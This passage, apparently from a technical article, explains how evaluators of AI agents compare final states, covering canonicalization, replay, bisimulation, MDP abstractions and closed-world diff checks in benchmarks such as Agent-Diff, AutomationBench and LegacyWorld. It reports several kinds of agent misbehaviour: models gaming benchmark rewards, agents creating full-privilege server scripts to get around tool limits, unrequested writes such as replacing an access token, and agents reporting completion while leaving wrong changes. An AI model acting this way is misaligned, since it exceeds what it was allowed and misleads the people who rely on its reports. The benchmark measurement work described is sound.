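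Comparing files with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, carries a similar risk. *Limit the Scope of Git Diff* (2025), a network engineering blog post, shows a command that compares test results while ignoring lines labelled "_timestamp" and "_version". The version line changes from 1.9.4 to 1.9.4-post2. Someone who only wants to see which tests gave new results can ignore that change, but finding out why the results changed requires knowing that the software version also changed.

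Checking a condition on a field is often safer than ignoring the field. For the queue, the checker could require the existing tickets to stay in the same order relative to one another. For an update time, it could require the new value to fall within the run and allow a change only if another field in the same record also changed. The checker would then detect an agent that opened and saved an unrelated record without editing it. Conditions take longer to write than a list of fields to ignore, so they are best used first for fields that people or other programs act on.

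### Finding uncontrolled fields by replay

A large application has too many timestamps and random codes to list from memory. A practical way to find them is to run one fixed script of actions several times from the same starting state and compare the final states field by field. Since the actions are the same in every run, any difference must come from the environment. The fields that differ are candidates for masking, renaming or a condition.

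A field that varies by itself is only a candidate for removal, because it can still depend on the agent's choices. The payment deadline in the earlier example changes whenever the script runs on a different day, but the agent still decides whether it is 30 or 60 days away.

Repeating a script can also fail to reveal values that vary, as with the password-reset codes that Liu and Lu found in AppWorld. A program generates its "random" values from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Liu and Lu replayed each of the four affected cases twice with the seed set as originally configured, and twice more with the seed reset before every interaction. The two repeats under each policy produced identical database contents, but the phone app's tables differed between policies in all four cases. Row order could not explain the difference, because they had sorted each table's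 rows before comparing them. A tester who repeated the script under only one policy would have concluded that the reset codes never vary.

The tester therefore has to change the conditions between replays. The Apache Software Foundation lists details that break reproducibility in software packages: the user's name, the date and time, host names and network addresses, absolute file paths, tool versions and automatic build numbers. Most of these can also appear in an agent's files or records. A good set of replays would vary them along with the random seed.

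Replaying a script can miss fields that rarely vary. If a field takes an unusual value in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n replays all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a value that appears in 1% of runs, ten replays miss it about 90% of the time, and a tester needs about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. Even then, a script that never requests a password reset won't reveal that reset codes vary, so each type of action an agent can take needs a script that uses it.

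### Preventing differences before they arise

Software developers face a similar comparison problem when they compile a program twice. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts, the files the build is meant to produce. The software's authors or distributors decide which artifacts this exact comparison covers, usually leaving out build logs, and which parts of the build environment are relevant.

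The preferred approach is to keep the variation out of the files. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) calls timestamps by far the biggest source of differences and recommends leaving them out. Where a file format requires a timestamp, a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH supplies a fixed one, usually the date the source code last changed. The designer of an agent sandbox can likewise fix the clock and the random seed, so the checker has less to mask.

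Starting the ticket counter at the same number does not help if two agents create their tickets in a different order. Fixing random values can also change how an application behaves. In one reconstruction, Liu and Lu reset the seed before every interaction, and every login returned the same token.

Sharma and colleagues measured how often canonicalization after a build can make differing files match. They took 12,283 files from published Java packages that came out differently when rebuilt. Google's OSS-Rebuild tool, which standardizes details such as file order and modification times inside archives, made 1,165 of them (9.48%) match. When Sharma and colleagues extended it to remove details such as the builder's user name and information from version control, 3,303 (26.89%) matched. Many of the remaining differences had causes that a canonical form shouldn't hide, such as a different compiler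 version or a missing file.

They also warn that careless canonicalization can make different builds look the same. The names of code branches, for example, have no standard format, so a rule for removing them may delete something meaningful. Such a mistake could hide an attack. In 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library found in almost all Linux systems. The backdoor was in the official download but not in the public code repository, so comparing the download with a fresh build could have exposed it, unless canonicalization had removed the affected part.

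*Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (2024) defines four levels of equivalence to handle this trade-off. A match between very different builds is valuable because it is evidence that nobody compromised the platforms that produced them. But such builds may match only at a looser level, which has more complex rules and deserves less trust. The loosest level accepts instructions that are similar but not necessarily equivalent, and it need not be transitive.

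A tester could also report the strictest comparison that two states pass: identical bytes, identical data after parsing, or identical data only after masking and renaming. States A and B match only after masking, so they count as the same outcome only if modification times don't matter.

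## Deciding by what an observer could detect, now or later

Whether modification times matter depends on who reads them, and the same is true of everything else a canonical form removes. In state B, totals.csv has no newline at the end, which is harmless if the office only reads the file. But if another program later appends a line containing 99.00, the file in state A will have two rows, 250.50 and 99.00, while the file in state B will have one, 250.5099.00. The author of the canonical form would have had to know about that program to get the rule right.

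A more principled approach is to count two final states as the same outcome if no observer could detect a difference, either by looking now or by doing something first and then looking. The observers are the people and programs that will use the final state.

### Observers and their tests

Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026), in *NetAgentBench*, a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, define what it means for two states to look the same now. The benchmark has a finite list of read commands, and obs(s, r) is what command r returns in state s. Two states are observationally equivalent if

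obs(s₁, r) = obs(s₂, r) for every read command r.

To include later actions, let a test be any permitted sequence of actions followed by a query, and let T be the set of tests the chosen observers can perform. Then s ~ t if every test in T gives the same result from s as from t, or the same probabilities if the results are partly random. This is an equivalence relation because the function that maps each state to its list of test results is an abstraction function.

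Adding a test to T can split classes but never merge them, because two states that agree on every test in the longer list also agree on every test in the shorter one.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the tests available to agents with tasks such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. If the search tool returns only the first match, a database with one such reservation can look the same as a database with two. A tool that also returns the number of matches distinguishes them. A tool that lists every match does too, and also distinguishes databases that differ in the details of the second reservation.

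Zhao and colleagues prove that if every permitted read gives the same results in two situations, any agent is equally likely to act before asking the user a question in both. This is the best argument for the definition, since an observer's behavior can't depend on a difference it can't detect.

Observers do not always use the tests they have. When the tool showed only one reservation but gave a count of two, Zhao and colleagues found that 36 earlier models still acted in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when the tool listed both. The newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second reservation and then never acted. T should therefore contain the tests observers could run, even if they usually don't run them.

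*State2State* (2026), a method for training agents, gives the agent a target observation and counts the task as done when the current observation matches it. This is practical when the environment's internal state is inaccessible, but it treats all states that look alike at that moment as the same outcome.

### State D: an archive made of links

Suppose an agent moves the three 2026 invoices to a temporary folder and fills archive/2026/ with links to them. A link stores the location of another file, so opening the link opens that file. In this final state, D, the total is correct and the 2025 invoice is still in inbox/. Anyone who opens the acme invoice in archive/2026/ sees the same document as in state A, and a checker that opens the files and compares their contents reports a match.

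Emptying the temporary folder leaves the archive in state A unaffected but breaks all three links in state D. The test "empty the temporary folder, then open acme" therefore distinguishes the two states, so the checker's result was a false match.

The checker could reject links, which would catch state D, but it would also reject a run that links to a permanent folder, and the office might find that run acceptable. The office needs to be able to open the invoices next month and may not care how the file system stores them.

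### Bisimulation and partition refinement

Bisimulation takes all later actions into account at once. Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022), in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*, define it for a system with states, actions and a starting partition, which here groups the states by a label such as "the office can open the invoices". A symmetric relation R is a bisimulation if, whenever R relates s to t:

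1. s and t have the same label.
2. If an action can lead from s to a state s′, the same action can lead from t to some state t′ such that R relates s′ to t′.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. When each action always has exactly one result, two states are bisimilar if and only if no sequence of actions leads them to different labels. When actions can have several results, bisimulation can be stricter than this test, because it also compares which choices remain after each action.

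Suppose a nightly cleanup deletes every file that was already in the temporary folder the night before. A new file therefore survives its first cleanup and is deleted in the second. The office reads only totals.csv, and the label is whether the office can open the invoices.

| State | Contents of archive/2026/ | Can the office open the invoices? | State after the next cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary files | Yes | A |
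| B | Ordinary files with later modification times | Yes | B |
| K | Links to a permanent folder | Yes | K |
| D | Links to new files in the temporary folder | Yes | D₁ |
| D₁ | Links to temporary files that have survived one cleanup | Yes | D₂ |
| D₂ | Links to deleted files | No | D₂ |

The partition-refinement algorithm finds the classes. It starts by grouping the states by label, then looks for an unstable class, where an action leads some but not all of the states into a particular class. It splits the unstable class and repeats until every class is stable.

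| Stage | Classes |
|---|---|
| Labels only | {A, B, K, D, D₁}, {D₂} |
| After one pass | {A, B, K, D}, {D₁}, {D₂} |
| After two passes | {A, B, K}, {D}, {D₁}, {D₂} |

In the first pass, D₁ leaves the large class because the cleanup turns it into D₂, while the other four states still have readable invoices after the cleanup. In the second pass, D leaves because the cleanup turns it into D₁, which now has its own class. A third pass makes no further changes.

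The algorithm produces the coarsest stable partition that respects the labels, so it separates states only when the labels or stability require it. K stays in the same class as A even though K consists of links, because those links never break.

The result still depends heavily on the starting labels. If all six states started in one class, the cleanup would always lead from that class back to itself, so the class would never split and the broken archive would count as the same outcome as A.

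Each pass looks one action further ahead. D separates from A in the second pass, so the shortest test that distinguishes them is to run the cleanup twice and then open an invoice. A checker that reports a difference should print this sequence so that a person can replay it. In systems where actions have several possible results, a logical formula replaces the sequence. *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable* (2023) shows that finding the smallest such formula is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but a checker can use a formula that isn't the smallest.

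### How much of the future must match

Bisimulation preserves every later difference in the labels. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) compared it with weaker requirements in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated decisions. In each state s, the decision maker chooses an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of an action under a policy is the expected total reward from taking the action and then following the policy, usually with later rewards discounted.

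The strictest of their five abstractions preserves the whole model. Two states s and t may share a class only if, for every action a and every class C,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and Σ P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | t, a),

where both sums run over the states s′ in C. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the abstractions with this property are exactly those that bisimulation equivalences produce.

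To apply all five abstractions to the invoices, suppose the office can either run a backup or wait each evening before the cleanup. Running the backup gives a reward of 1 and replaces any working links with ordinary files. Waiting gives a reward of 0, and missing invoices reduce the reward by 100 every evening. The table uses the definitions in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* and shows the coarsest classes that each abstraction allows.

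| What must match | Classes | What a match guarantees | What a match can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each class | {A, B, K}, {D}, {D₁}, {D₂} | The same future rewards for the same later actions | Details that never affect a reward |
| Value of each action under every policy | {A, B, K}, {D}, {D₁}, {D₂} | The same expected total under any policy | When gains and losses occur |
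| Value of each action if all later choices are optimal | {A, B, K, D}, {D₁}, {D₂} | The same expected total after any next action, if later choices are optimal | Losses from later mistakes |
| Best action and its value | {A, B, K, D, D₁}, {D₂} | The same expected total if every choice is optimal | Losses from a mistake this evening |
| Best action only | All six together | The same advice about what to do next | Losses that have already happened |

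If the office makes optimal choices, D is as good as A because tomorrow's backup will still save the invoices. In D₁ the office has to run the backup tonight, so waiting has a lower value, but the best action and its value are the same as in A. In D₂ the invoices are gone, but running the backup is still the best action, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action treats D₂ as equivalent to A.

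Li and colleagues designed these abstractions to make planning easier. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarizes the guarantees. The abstractions in the first four rows of the table all preserve an optimal policy, but planning with the abstraction that preserves only the best action can produce a worse policy. With the abstraction that preserves the best action and its value, Q-learning, a standard learning method, may fail to converge unless the agent keeps its behaviour fixed while it learns.

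An evaluator has a different aim and should not assume that the office will always make the best choice. Comparing states by their optimal values would accept state D because somebody could still recover the invoices, even if nobody knows they need recovering. Preserving the whole model is the safest of the five for comparing outcomes.

Two states can also differ when their values are correctly calculated and equal. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can happen when different immediate rewards and different futures cancel out. Without discounting, a fee of 10 today has the same value as a fee of 10 next month, but the office's accounts for this month would differ.

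Li and colleagues ranked preserving the whole model as stricter than preserving values under every policy. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) shows that this ordering can fail if the policy depends on details that the abstraction leaves out. Suppose the office backs up only folders that changed after 10:05. The archive changed at 10:02 in state A and at 10:09 in state B, so the office backs up the archive only in B, and the two states no longer have the same value. The second row of the table therefore assumes that the policy does not depend on modification times or on whether a file is an ordinary file or a permanent link. If the office uses such details, they belong in the labels.

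### A router configuration that works the first time

Twabi and colleagues describe a configuration that passes a static check but may fail when a tool reapplies it. It uses OSPF, a protocol routers use to exchange route information. Neighbouring routers send each other regular "hello" messages, and a router drops the connection if it stops receiving them. The agent's commands start OSPF, make all the router's interfaces passive so they send no hello messages, and then make the interface eth0 active again. This works on an unconfigured router.

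Network tools often reapply a configuration to undo unplanned changes. If eth0 already has a working connection when this happens, the command that makes all interfaces passive briefly stops it from sending hello messages, and the neighbouring router may drop the connection. This is an illustration, and Twabi and colleagues don't measure how often it happens.

Suppose another agent makes the other interfaces passive one at a time and never changes eth0. Both networks carry the same traffic, and a ping, which checks whether one machine can reach another, succeeds in both. The runs differ when a tool executes their commands again. A comparison can detect this only if it treats the saved commands as part of the outcome and includes rerunning them among its tests.

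*NetAgentBench* has a robustness score that partly tests for differences an observer could detect later. The benchmark runs the agent's configuration commands again from the final state and gives a score of 1 only if the network meets every requirement both before and after. But it checks the network after it has settled, so a connection can drop and recover without lowering the score. Detecting the interruption would require sending pings while the commands run. Writes still pending at scoring time are a related problem. Twabi and colleagues also note that success from one final state is necessary but not sufficient, because the same commands may fail from another acceptable state.

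### Choosing the observers

Almost any two states differ to some observer. A program that copies recently changed files could treat A and B differently, and if every conceivable observer counts, the relation becomes nearly as strict as byte equality. The practical answer is to declare the observers for each task. For the invoices, the list might look like this:

| Observer | Tests | Classes |
|---|---|---|
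| Payment program | Read the figure in totals.csv | All six together |
| Office worker | Open the invoices now or after later cleanups | {A, B, K}, {D}, {D₁}, {D₂} |
| Auditor | Do the same, and check whether the archive holds ordinary files | {A, B}, {K}, {D}, {D₁}, {D₂} |

The comparison uses all the tests together, so it produces the auditor's five classes. If no auditor will ever inspect the archive, that row can be removed, and K then counts as the same outcome as A.

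Dong, Xu and Lin make a similar choice for a calendar service in *A Situation Calculus-based Approach To Model Ubiquitous Information Services*. If the service uses a clock only to time-stamp its log, they treat situations that differ only in the clock reading as functionally the same. They argue that a situation can be specified by how it could develop from then on, since people usually care more about future behaviour than about the record of the past. That assumption may not hold for an auditor, who may care about the record.

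A declared list of observers doesn't protect one that nobody thought of, such as a search program the office installs next year. But it is easier to criticize than a list of ignored fields, because a reader who knows the office can notice that an observer is missing.

### Limiting the tests

Even with three observers, nobody can try every future sequence of actions. With ten possible actions, there are a million sequences of length six. A tester can set a bounded horizon, a limit on how far ahead the tests go. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) calls two environments m-equivalent if an agent can't work out which one it is in during the first m turns.

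A horizon excludes everything that happens after it. With a horizon of one cleanup, D counts as the same outcome as A. If the temporary folder kept files for 30 days, a week of cleanups would not reveal the problem. The horizon should therefore be based on dates that matter in the environment, such as retention periods and payment deadlines. Twabi and colleagues keep some of this information by sorting timers into active, near expiry and expired, which distinguishes a timer about to run out from one that has just started.

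A tester can also sample by copying both final states, running the same randomly chosen sequences from each, and comparing the results. This works well for differences that many sequences reveal, but poorly for slow failures. In the backup example, only one of the four possible two-evening sequences, waiting twice, breaks the links in D. With 30-day retention, the links break only if the office waits 30 evenings in a row, which is one of 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible sequences. A tester who knows the retention period can instead find the problem with one test by moving the sandbox's clock forward.

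Each probe should start from a fresh copy, because the previous one may have changed the state. Copies can also reveal differences that no single sequence of probes could. In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent can take either of two actions but not both, and each action has two equally likely results. In one environment the two results are independent, while in another a hidden starting state determines both. A single agent can't distinguish these environments, but several agents sharing one environment can try both actions and see whether the results are linked. A tester with several copies of a state can do the same if the copies preserve the random seed.

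### The cost of exact equivalence

Partition refinement is fast for a system of moderate size. For a system with n states and m transitions, the widely used Paige-Tarjan algorithm takes time proportional to m log n at worst. Groote and colleagues prove that partition-refinement algorithms can't be substantially faster in general.

The number of states makes this difficult. Forty tickets, each open or closed, give 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. *Arenas of Finite State Machines* (2011) finds that the time needed to check bisimulation grows exponentially with the number of component machines if the checker first combines them into one large machine. Its alternative compares the networks of machines without combining them, in time that grows only a little faster than the square of the number of machines. But someone still has to write an accurate model of the application, and the comparison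 will miss any behaviour that the model omits.

The problem can be worse for systems with infinitely many states. *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems* reports that no algorithm can decide bisimilarity in every case for programs whose communication channels can lose messages.

Exact equivalence may also be too strict to be useful. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, observe that it simplifies nothing in environments where no two situations are exactly alike, and they study approximate abstractions instead. An evaluator who uses approximate equivalence again faces the problem that closeness is not transitive.

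To compare two runs, the tester can run the declared observers' tests from the two final states, up to the chosen horizon, without working out the classes of all possible states. If a test gives different results and keeps doing so from fresh copies, the states differ, and the test demonstrates the difference. If all the results agree, the tester has shown only that these tests found no difference, so the report should list the tests along with the match.

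## Side effects and the rule for unlisted changes

A list of tests covers only the observers that somebody declared. A tester can also list everything the run changed, whether or not a declared observer would notice. This list, called the state difference, records the items added, removed and modified. For state A, it contains three invoices removed from inbox/, the same three added to archive/2026/, and one new line in totals.csv. The 2025 invoice isn't on the list because the run didn't change it.

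The tester then sorts the changes into four groups:

- A required change must happen for the run to pass, such as the new line with 250.50.
- A permitted change may happen but doesn't have to, such as a new modification time on a folder.
- A forbidden change is one that the task's author ruled out by name, such as an edit to an invoice already in the archive.
- An unlisted change is anything else.

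Let Δ be the state difference, and let R, P and F be the required, permitted and forbidden changes. A checker that ignores unlisted changes passes the run if R ⊆ Δ and Δ contains nothing from F. A checker that follows the closed-world rule passes it only if

R ⊆ Δ ⊆ R ∪ P,

so every required change is present and every change present is either required or permitted. The two checkers can disagree only when Δ contains an unlisted change.

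Suppose an agent files the three invoices, records the total, and then deletes the 2025 invoice, perhaps because it takes the leftover file for clutter. The final state, C, includes every required change. If the task's author didn't forbid the deletion, the checker that ignores unlisted changes passes the run, but the closed-world checker fails it.

A tester can also use this sorting to compare two runs. If both began in the same state, the tester can remove the permitted changes from each state difference and compare what is left. Removing the permitted changes is an abstraction function of the starting and final states, so it gives an equivalence relation. That relation puts state C in a different outcome class from state A.

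### The frame problem

A task author who tries to forbid every kind of damage by name faces a version of the frame problem, which is the difficulty of formally describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves the same. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) gives the example of proving that one person can get into conversation with another by telephone. The proof required an added assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts that could change, mn such assumptions might be needed. The closed-world rule replaces the task author's list with one statement, that nothing else changed.

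Programmers write a similar statement in "modifies" clauses. Leino (2010) describes one version in *Dafny: An Automatic Program Verifier for Functional Correctness*. Dafny is a programming language with a tool that tries to prove that code meets its specification. A procedure's specification states what must be true when it finishes, and its modifies clause lists the existing objects it may change. The tool rejects a procedure that might change any other existing object, but allows it to create new objects without listing them.

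Applied to the invoices, Dafny's rule would reject state C but accept an extra new file. Exempting new objects makes sense inside a program, where other code can't reach a new object until it's given a reference to that object, but in an office, anyone who opens the folder can find a new file.

### Agent-Diff's method

*Agent-Diff*, which tests agents on copies of four office services, applies the closed-world rule to new items as well. Its sandbox stores each service as a set of database tables, such as one for messages and one for channels. The checker copies every table before the run (T_before) and after it (T_after), then computes three sets:

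- Added: T_after \ T_before, the rows in the later copy that are not in the earlier one.
- Removed: T_before \ T_after, the rows in the earlier copy that are not in the later one.
- Modified: pairs of rows with the same primary key and different contents.

Read literally, these formulas put a modified row in all three sets, because its new version exists only in the later copy and its old version only in the earlier one. A checker should therefore compare rows by key when filling the first two sets, or every edit will also look like an unexplained addition and deletion.

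The task's author writes a list of assertions about the difference. Each assertion gives a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields, and the number of records that should match. A run scores zero if it makes any change that no assertion covers, apart from changes to ignored fields. Otherwise its score is the number of assertions it satisfies, and it passes if it satisfies them all.

For the invoices, the checker could keep two tables. One, called "files", has a record for each file except totals.csv, with the file's path as the key. The other, "totals", has a record for each line of totals.csv. Because the path is the key, the state difference shows one removal and one addition whether the agent moves a file or copies it and deletes the original. If the key were a permanent file number, these two methods would produce different state differences for the same result.

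| Type of change | Table | Condition | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | files | acme in inbox/ | 1 |
| Added | files | acme in archive/2026/, with its original contents | 1 |
| Removed | files | birch in inbox/ | 1 |
| Added | files | birch in archive/2026/, with its original contents | 1 |
| Removed | files | cole in inbox/ | 1 |
| Added | files | cole in archive/2026/, with its original contents | 1 |
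| Added | totals | The amount is 250.50 | 1 |

Separate assertions for each invoice are longer but safer. A single assertion that checked for the three filenames and the three contents, but not which contents belonged to which file, would accept an archive in which acme and birch had swapped contents.

The specification doesn't mention the 2025 invoice and doesn't need to. Here is how it treats five results, including one with an extra file called agent.log.

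| Result | Assertions satisfied | Unexplained change | Verdict if the checker ignores it | Closed-world verdict | Agent-Diff score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 7 | None | Pass | Pass | 7 |
| State C | 7 | The 2025 invoice removed | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| State A plus agent.log | 7 | agent.log added | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| Two invoices filed, no total written | 4 | None | Fail | Fail | 4 |
| Three invoices filed, total of 200.00 | 6 | A line with the wrong amount added | Fail | Fail | 0 |

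The scores are harsher than the verdicts. An agent that gives up halfway gets 4 points, while one that finishes the job but leaves a log file gets zero. The last run also gets zero for its wrong total, because no assertion covers a line containing 200.00. A zero can therefore mean that the agent caused damage, made a harmless extra change, made an ordinary mistake in the requested work, or did nothing.

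A loose assertion can let an unwanted change pass the closed-world rule. *Evaluation DSL*, a page of Agent-Diff's documentation, lets authors write a minimum or maximum instead of an exact count. If an author asks for at least three files removed from inbox/, without naming them, that assertion also covers the deletion of the 2025 invoice, so state C would pass even with the rule switched on. The page describes its "strict" setting only as a check for additional field changes, which could mean changes within a record and not whole records. A tester who reuses the tool should try it on something like state C before relying on it.

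Pysklo and colleagues start each run in a fresh, isolated copy of the service, and the closed-world rule depends on this. In a live workspace, another person's message could arrive during the run and count against the agent.

The evaluation covered nine models released in 2025, with three attempts at each task and no documentation for the services. Pass rates ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 76% for DeepSeek v3.2, and overall scores ranged from 38.0 to 88.1 out of 100. The two measures can rank models differently. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.9 and passed 52% of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.8 and passed 67%. Neither measure shows how many runs failed because of an unexpected change, so we can't tell from them how often the closed-world rule rejected harmless work.

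### The extra log file

Whether agent.log should fail the run depends on its location and contents. Suppose it is a 3-kilobyte list of the commands the agent ran, stored in work/, a folder that only the agent's account uses. It harms nobody there and could help someone trace an error later.

The same log file could cause trouble in inbox/. If the office's accounting program tries to read every new file there as an invoice, the log will produce an error or hold up the invoices behind it. An agent that logs every screen it sees could also fill the folder's storage and prevent the next invoice from arriving. If the log contains a login token or a supplier's bank details, putting it in a shared folder exposes them to everyone with access.

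The quick fix is to ignore all files ending in ".log". That would pass every one of these runs, along with a run that deletes the office's existing access log. A better permission covers one type of change and limits its place, file type and size. In Agent-Diff's notation, it could look like this, provided the table of files has these fields:

```json
{
  "diff_type": "added",
  "entity": "files",
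  "where": {
    "folder": {"eq": "work"},
    "name": {"eq": "agent.log"},
    "type": {"eq": "text/plain"},
    "size": {"lte": 100000}
  },
  "expected_count": {"max": 1}
}
```

The maximum of one, with no minimum, makes the file optional. (A run that does nothing satisfies this assertion too, so a permission like this should not earn points.)

| What happened | Should it pass? | Result with the bounded permission |
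|---|---|---|
| A 3-kilobyte log added to work/ | Yes | Pass |
| The same log added to inbox/ | No | Fail |
| A 2-gigabyte log added to work/ | No | Fail |
| The office's access log deleted | No | Fail |
| A 3-kilobyte log with a login token added to work/ | Depends on who can read it | Pass |

A size limit won't catch the case in the last row, because a token is short enough to fit under any sensible limit. Keeping the file in a private folder reduces the danger. The checker can also search the log for the token, since the sandbox issued it. This catches a secret copied verbatim, but it would miss one that the agent had encoded, or a bank account number that nobody thought to search for.

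The agent should also know the rule. A log in inbox/ is a clear mistake if the instruction requires temporary files to go in work/. Otherwise, the run fails for breaking a rule the agent had no way of knowing, although a careful agent might still keep its own files away from the invoices.

### Forbidding particular harms

Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, take the other approach and name the changes that must not happen. They use these prohibitions, which they call negative assertions, to stop an agent from passing by acting indiscriminately, such as by emailing everyone in the company to be sure of reaching the right person. Their benchmark comes from Zapier, a company that connects business applications, and has more than 1,200 tasks across 47 simulated apps.

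In one published task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent must look up a priority policy, put "[RESCHEDULED]" in the title of whichever has lower priority, and post a summary in a particular Slack channel. Six of the 11 checks are prohibitions. The higher-priority event must not have the label, four other entries must keep their titles, and no message may appear in the general channel.

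Each prohibition matches a mistake that an agent could easily make on this task. For example, one of the four protected entries has a description that mentions 2:00 PM in another time zone. If an agent violates a prohibition, the tester learns which mistake it made, which a bare report of an unlisted change wouldn't show. But the calendar also contains a team standup at 9:00 that none of the checks covers, so an agent that solved the task and deleted the standup would pass all 11. The published example is simplified, so the real checker may be stricter, but any list of named harms can leave some out.

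Some gaps in the checks show up only when an agent exploits them. Shepard and Salimans trained models with the benchmark's own scoring as the reward, found several ways the models gained reward without doing the work, and then tightened the checks.

*AutomationBench* gives no credit for partial work. In April 2026 the best scores were 9.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, 9.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7.6% for GPT-5.4. Models have since scored much higher on *AutomationBench-AA*, a variant run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. By late November 2026 Gemini 4 Neon led it with 79.3%.

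The two sets of scores are not comparable, because the variant measures the share of each task's objectives that the agent completes without breaking a prohibition. An agent that completes four of five objectives and breaks no prohibition scores zero under the original rule and 80% under the variant's. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% in April. When the variant launched in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best open-weights model at 27.8%, about ten points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies a score of roughly 38% for Gemini. This increase does not mean the model became four times as capable, though differences in tasks or settings may explain some of it.

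The variant also reports the objectives that agents complete regardless of violations. Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% on this measure, so broken prohibitions lowered its score by about 15 points. Small older models such as Gemma 3 12B had the fewest violations, 0.00 per task. This is probably weak evidence of caution, since agents that rarely manage to change anything have few chances to break a prohibition.

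### An audit of unrequested writes

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) examined how much damage a checker misses if it ignores unlisted changes. Their benchmark has 729 tasks on three business platforms, and its checkers confirm only that the requested state exists. The researchers compared agents that write commands in a terminal with agents that choose from a fixed catalogue of tools, using four models for each. They then reviewed every request to change data in 2,911 runs by terminal agents and 2,914 by tool-catalogue agents.

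Not every unrequested change is easy to recognize in such a record, so they counted two kinds that are.

| Type of task | Sign of an unrequested change | Terminal agents | Tool-catalogue agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create one record (ServiceNow only) | A second record in the same table | 2 of 200 runs | 0 of 200 runs |
| Look something up | Any write at all | 9 of 465 runs | 2 of 466 runs |

One of the two duplicates had passed because the checker tested only whether a matching record existed, and the agent had created two problem records where the task required one. The clearest unrequested write came in a task to read the access token for a news feed. Agents running on three of the four models tried to replace the token, which could have cut off anyone still using the old one.

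These low rates, all 2% or less, don't prove that either kind of agent is careful. The tool-catalogue agents succeeded on only 2% of the record-creation tasks, so they may have had few chances to create a duplicate. They also found ways around their limits. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, a tool-catalogue agent's most frequent write created a script that runs on the server with the account's full privileges.

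The audit covers the requests that agents sent and the replies they got, but it doesn't compare the platform's data before and after. It also leaves out agents that work through a browser, because a click that submits a form looks the same in the record as a click that opens a menu. The two counts don't cover tasks that update or delete records, where an agent could easily change the wrong one. Bechard and colleagues expect side effects to matter more on harder tasks, especially where one write automatically triggers further changes.

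### Clean failures and damaging failures

A pass rate treats all failures alike, although an office would much rather have an agent that gives up than one that deletes invoices. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, separate them. They tested six agents on 28 tasks in Windows programs, including software for dental practices and clinics. For each task they specified the starting state, the goal, the permitted changes and the forbidden side effects. They then sorted each run by what the agent reported and what the checker found:

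- Valid success: the agent reports completion, and the final state is correct.
- Invalid success: the agent reports completion, but it left a wrong or unintended change or returned a wrong answer.
- Valid failure: the agent doesn't complete the task, and the monitored data remain acceptable, which usually means unchanged.
- Invalid failure: the agent doesn't complete the task and leaves unintended changes behind.

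With instructions written by experts, the results were as follows. Each agent tried each task once, so one run is worth 3.6 percentage points.

| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
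| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 85.7% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reintjes and colleagues use "atomicity" to mean the share of runs that are valid successes or valid failures. GPT-5.4 scored 100% but completed only one task out of 28, so atomicity is useful only alongside the success rate. Across all six agents, 19 runs were invalid successes and 5 were invalid failures. Most of the invalid runs came with a report that the work was done, so nobody would have had an obvious reason to check them.

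Some of these bad results are required changes done wrongly rather than side effects. In one run, the agent added a new dental patient, as asked, but entered 4212505 as the insurance number instead of 1234567890. A lookup that returns the wrong patient number also counts as an invalid success, even if the agent changed nothing.

The four categories separate two results that get the same score in Agent-Diff. State C is an invalid success if the agent reports that it has finished, and doing nothing is a valid failure if the agent admits it. But the two methods treat partial work differently. An agent that files two invoices and stops gets 4 of 7 points in Agent-Diff. *LegacyWorld* usually counts a failure as valid only if the data stay unchanged, so the same run is an invalid failure there. The better treatment depends on whether the office can continue from a half-finished job or would first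 have to work out what the agent had done.

### Choosing a rule

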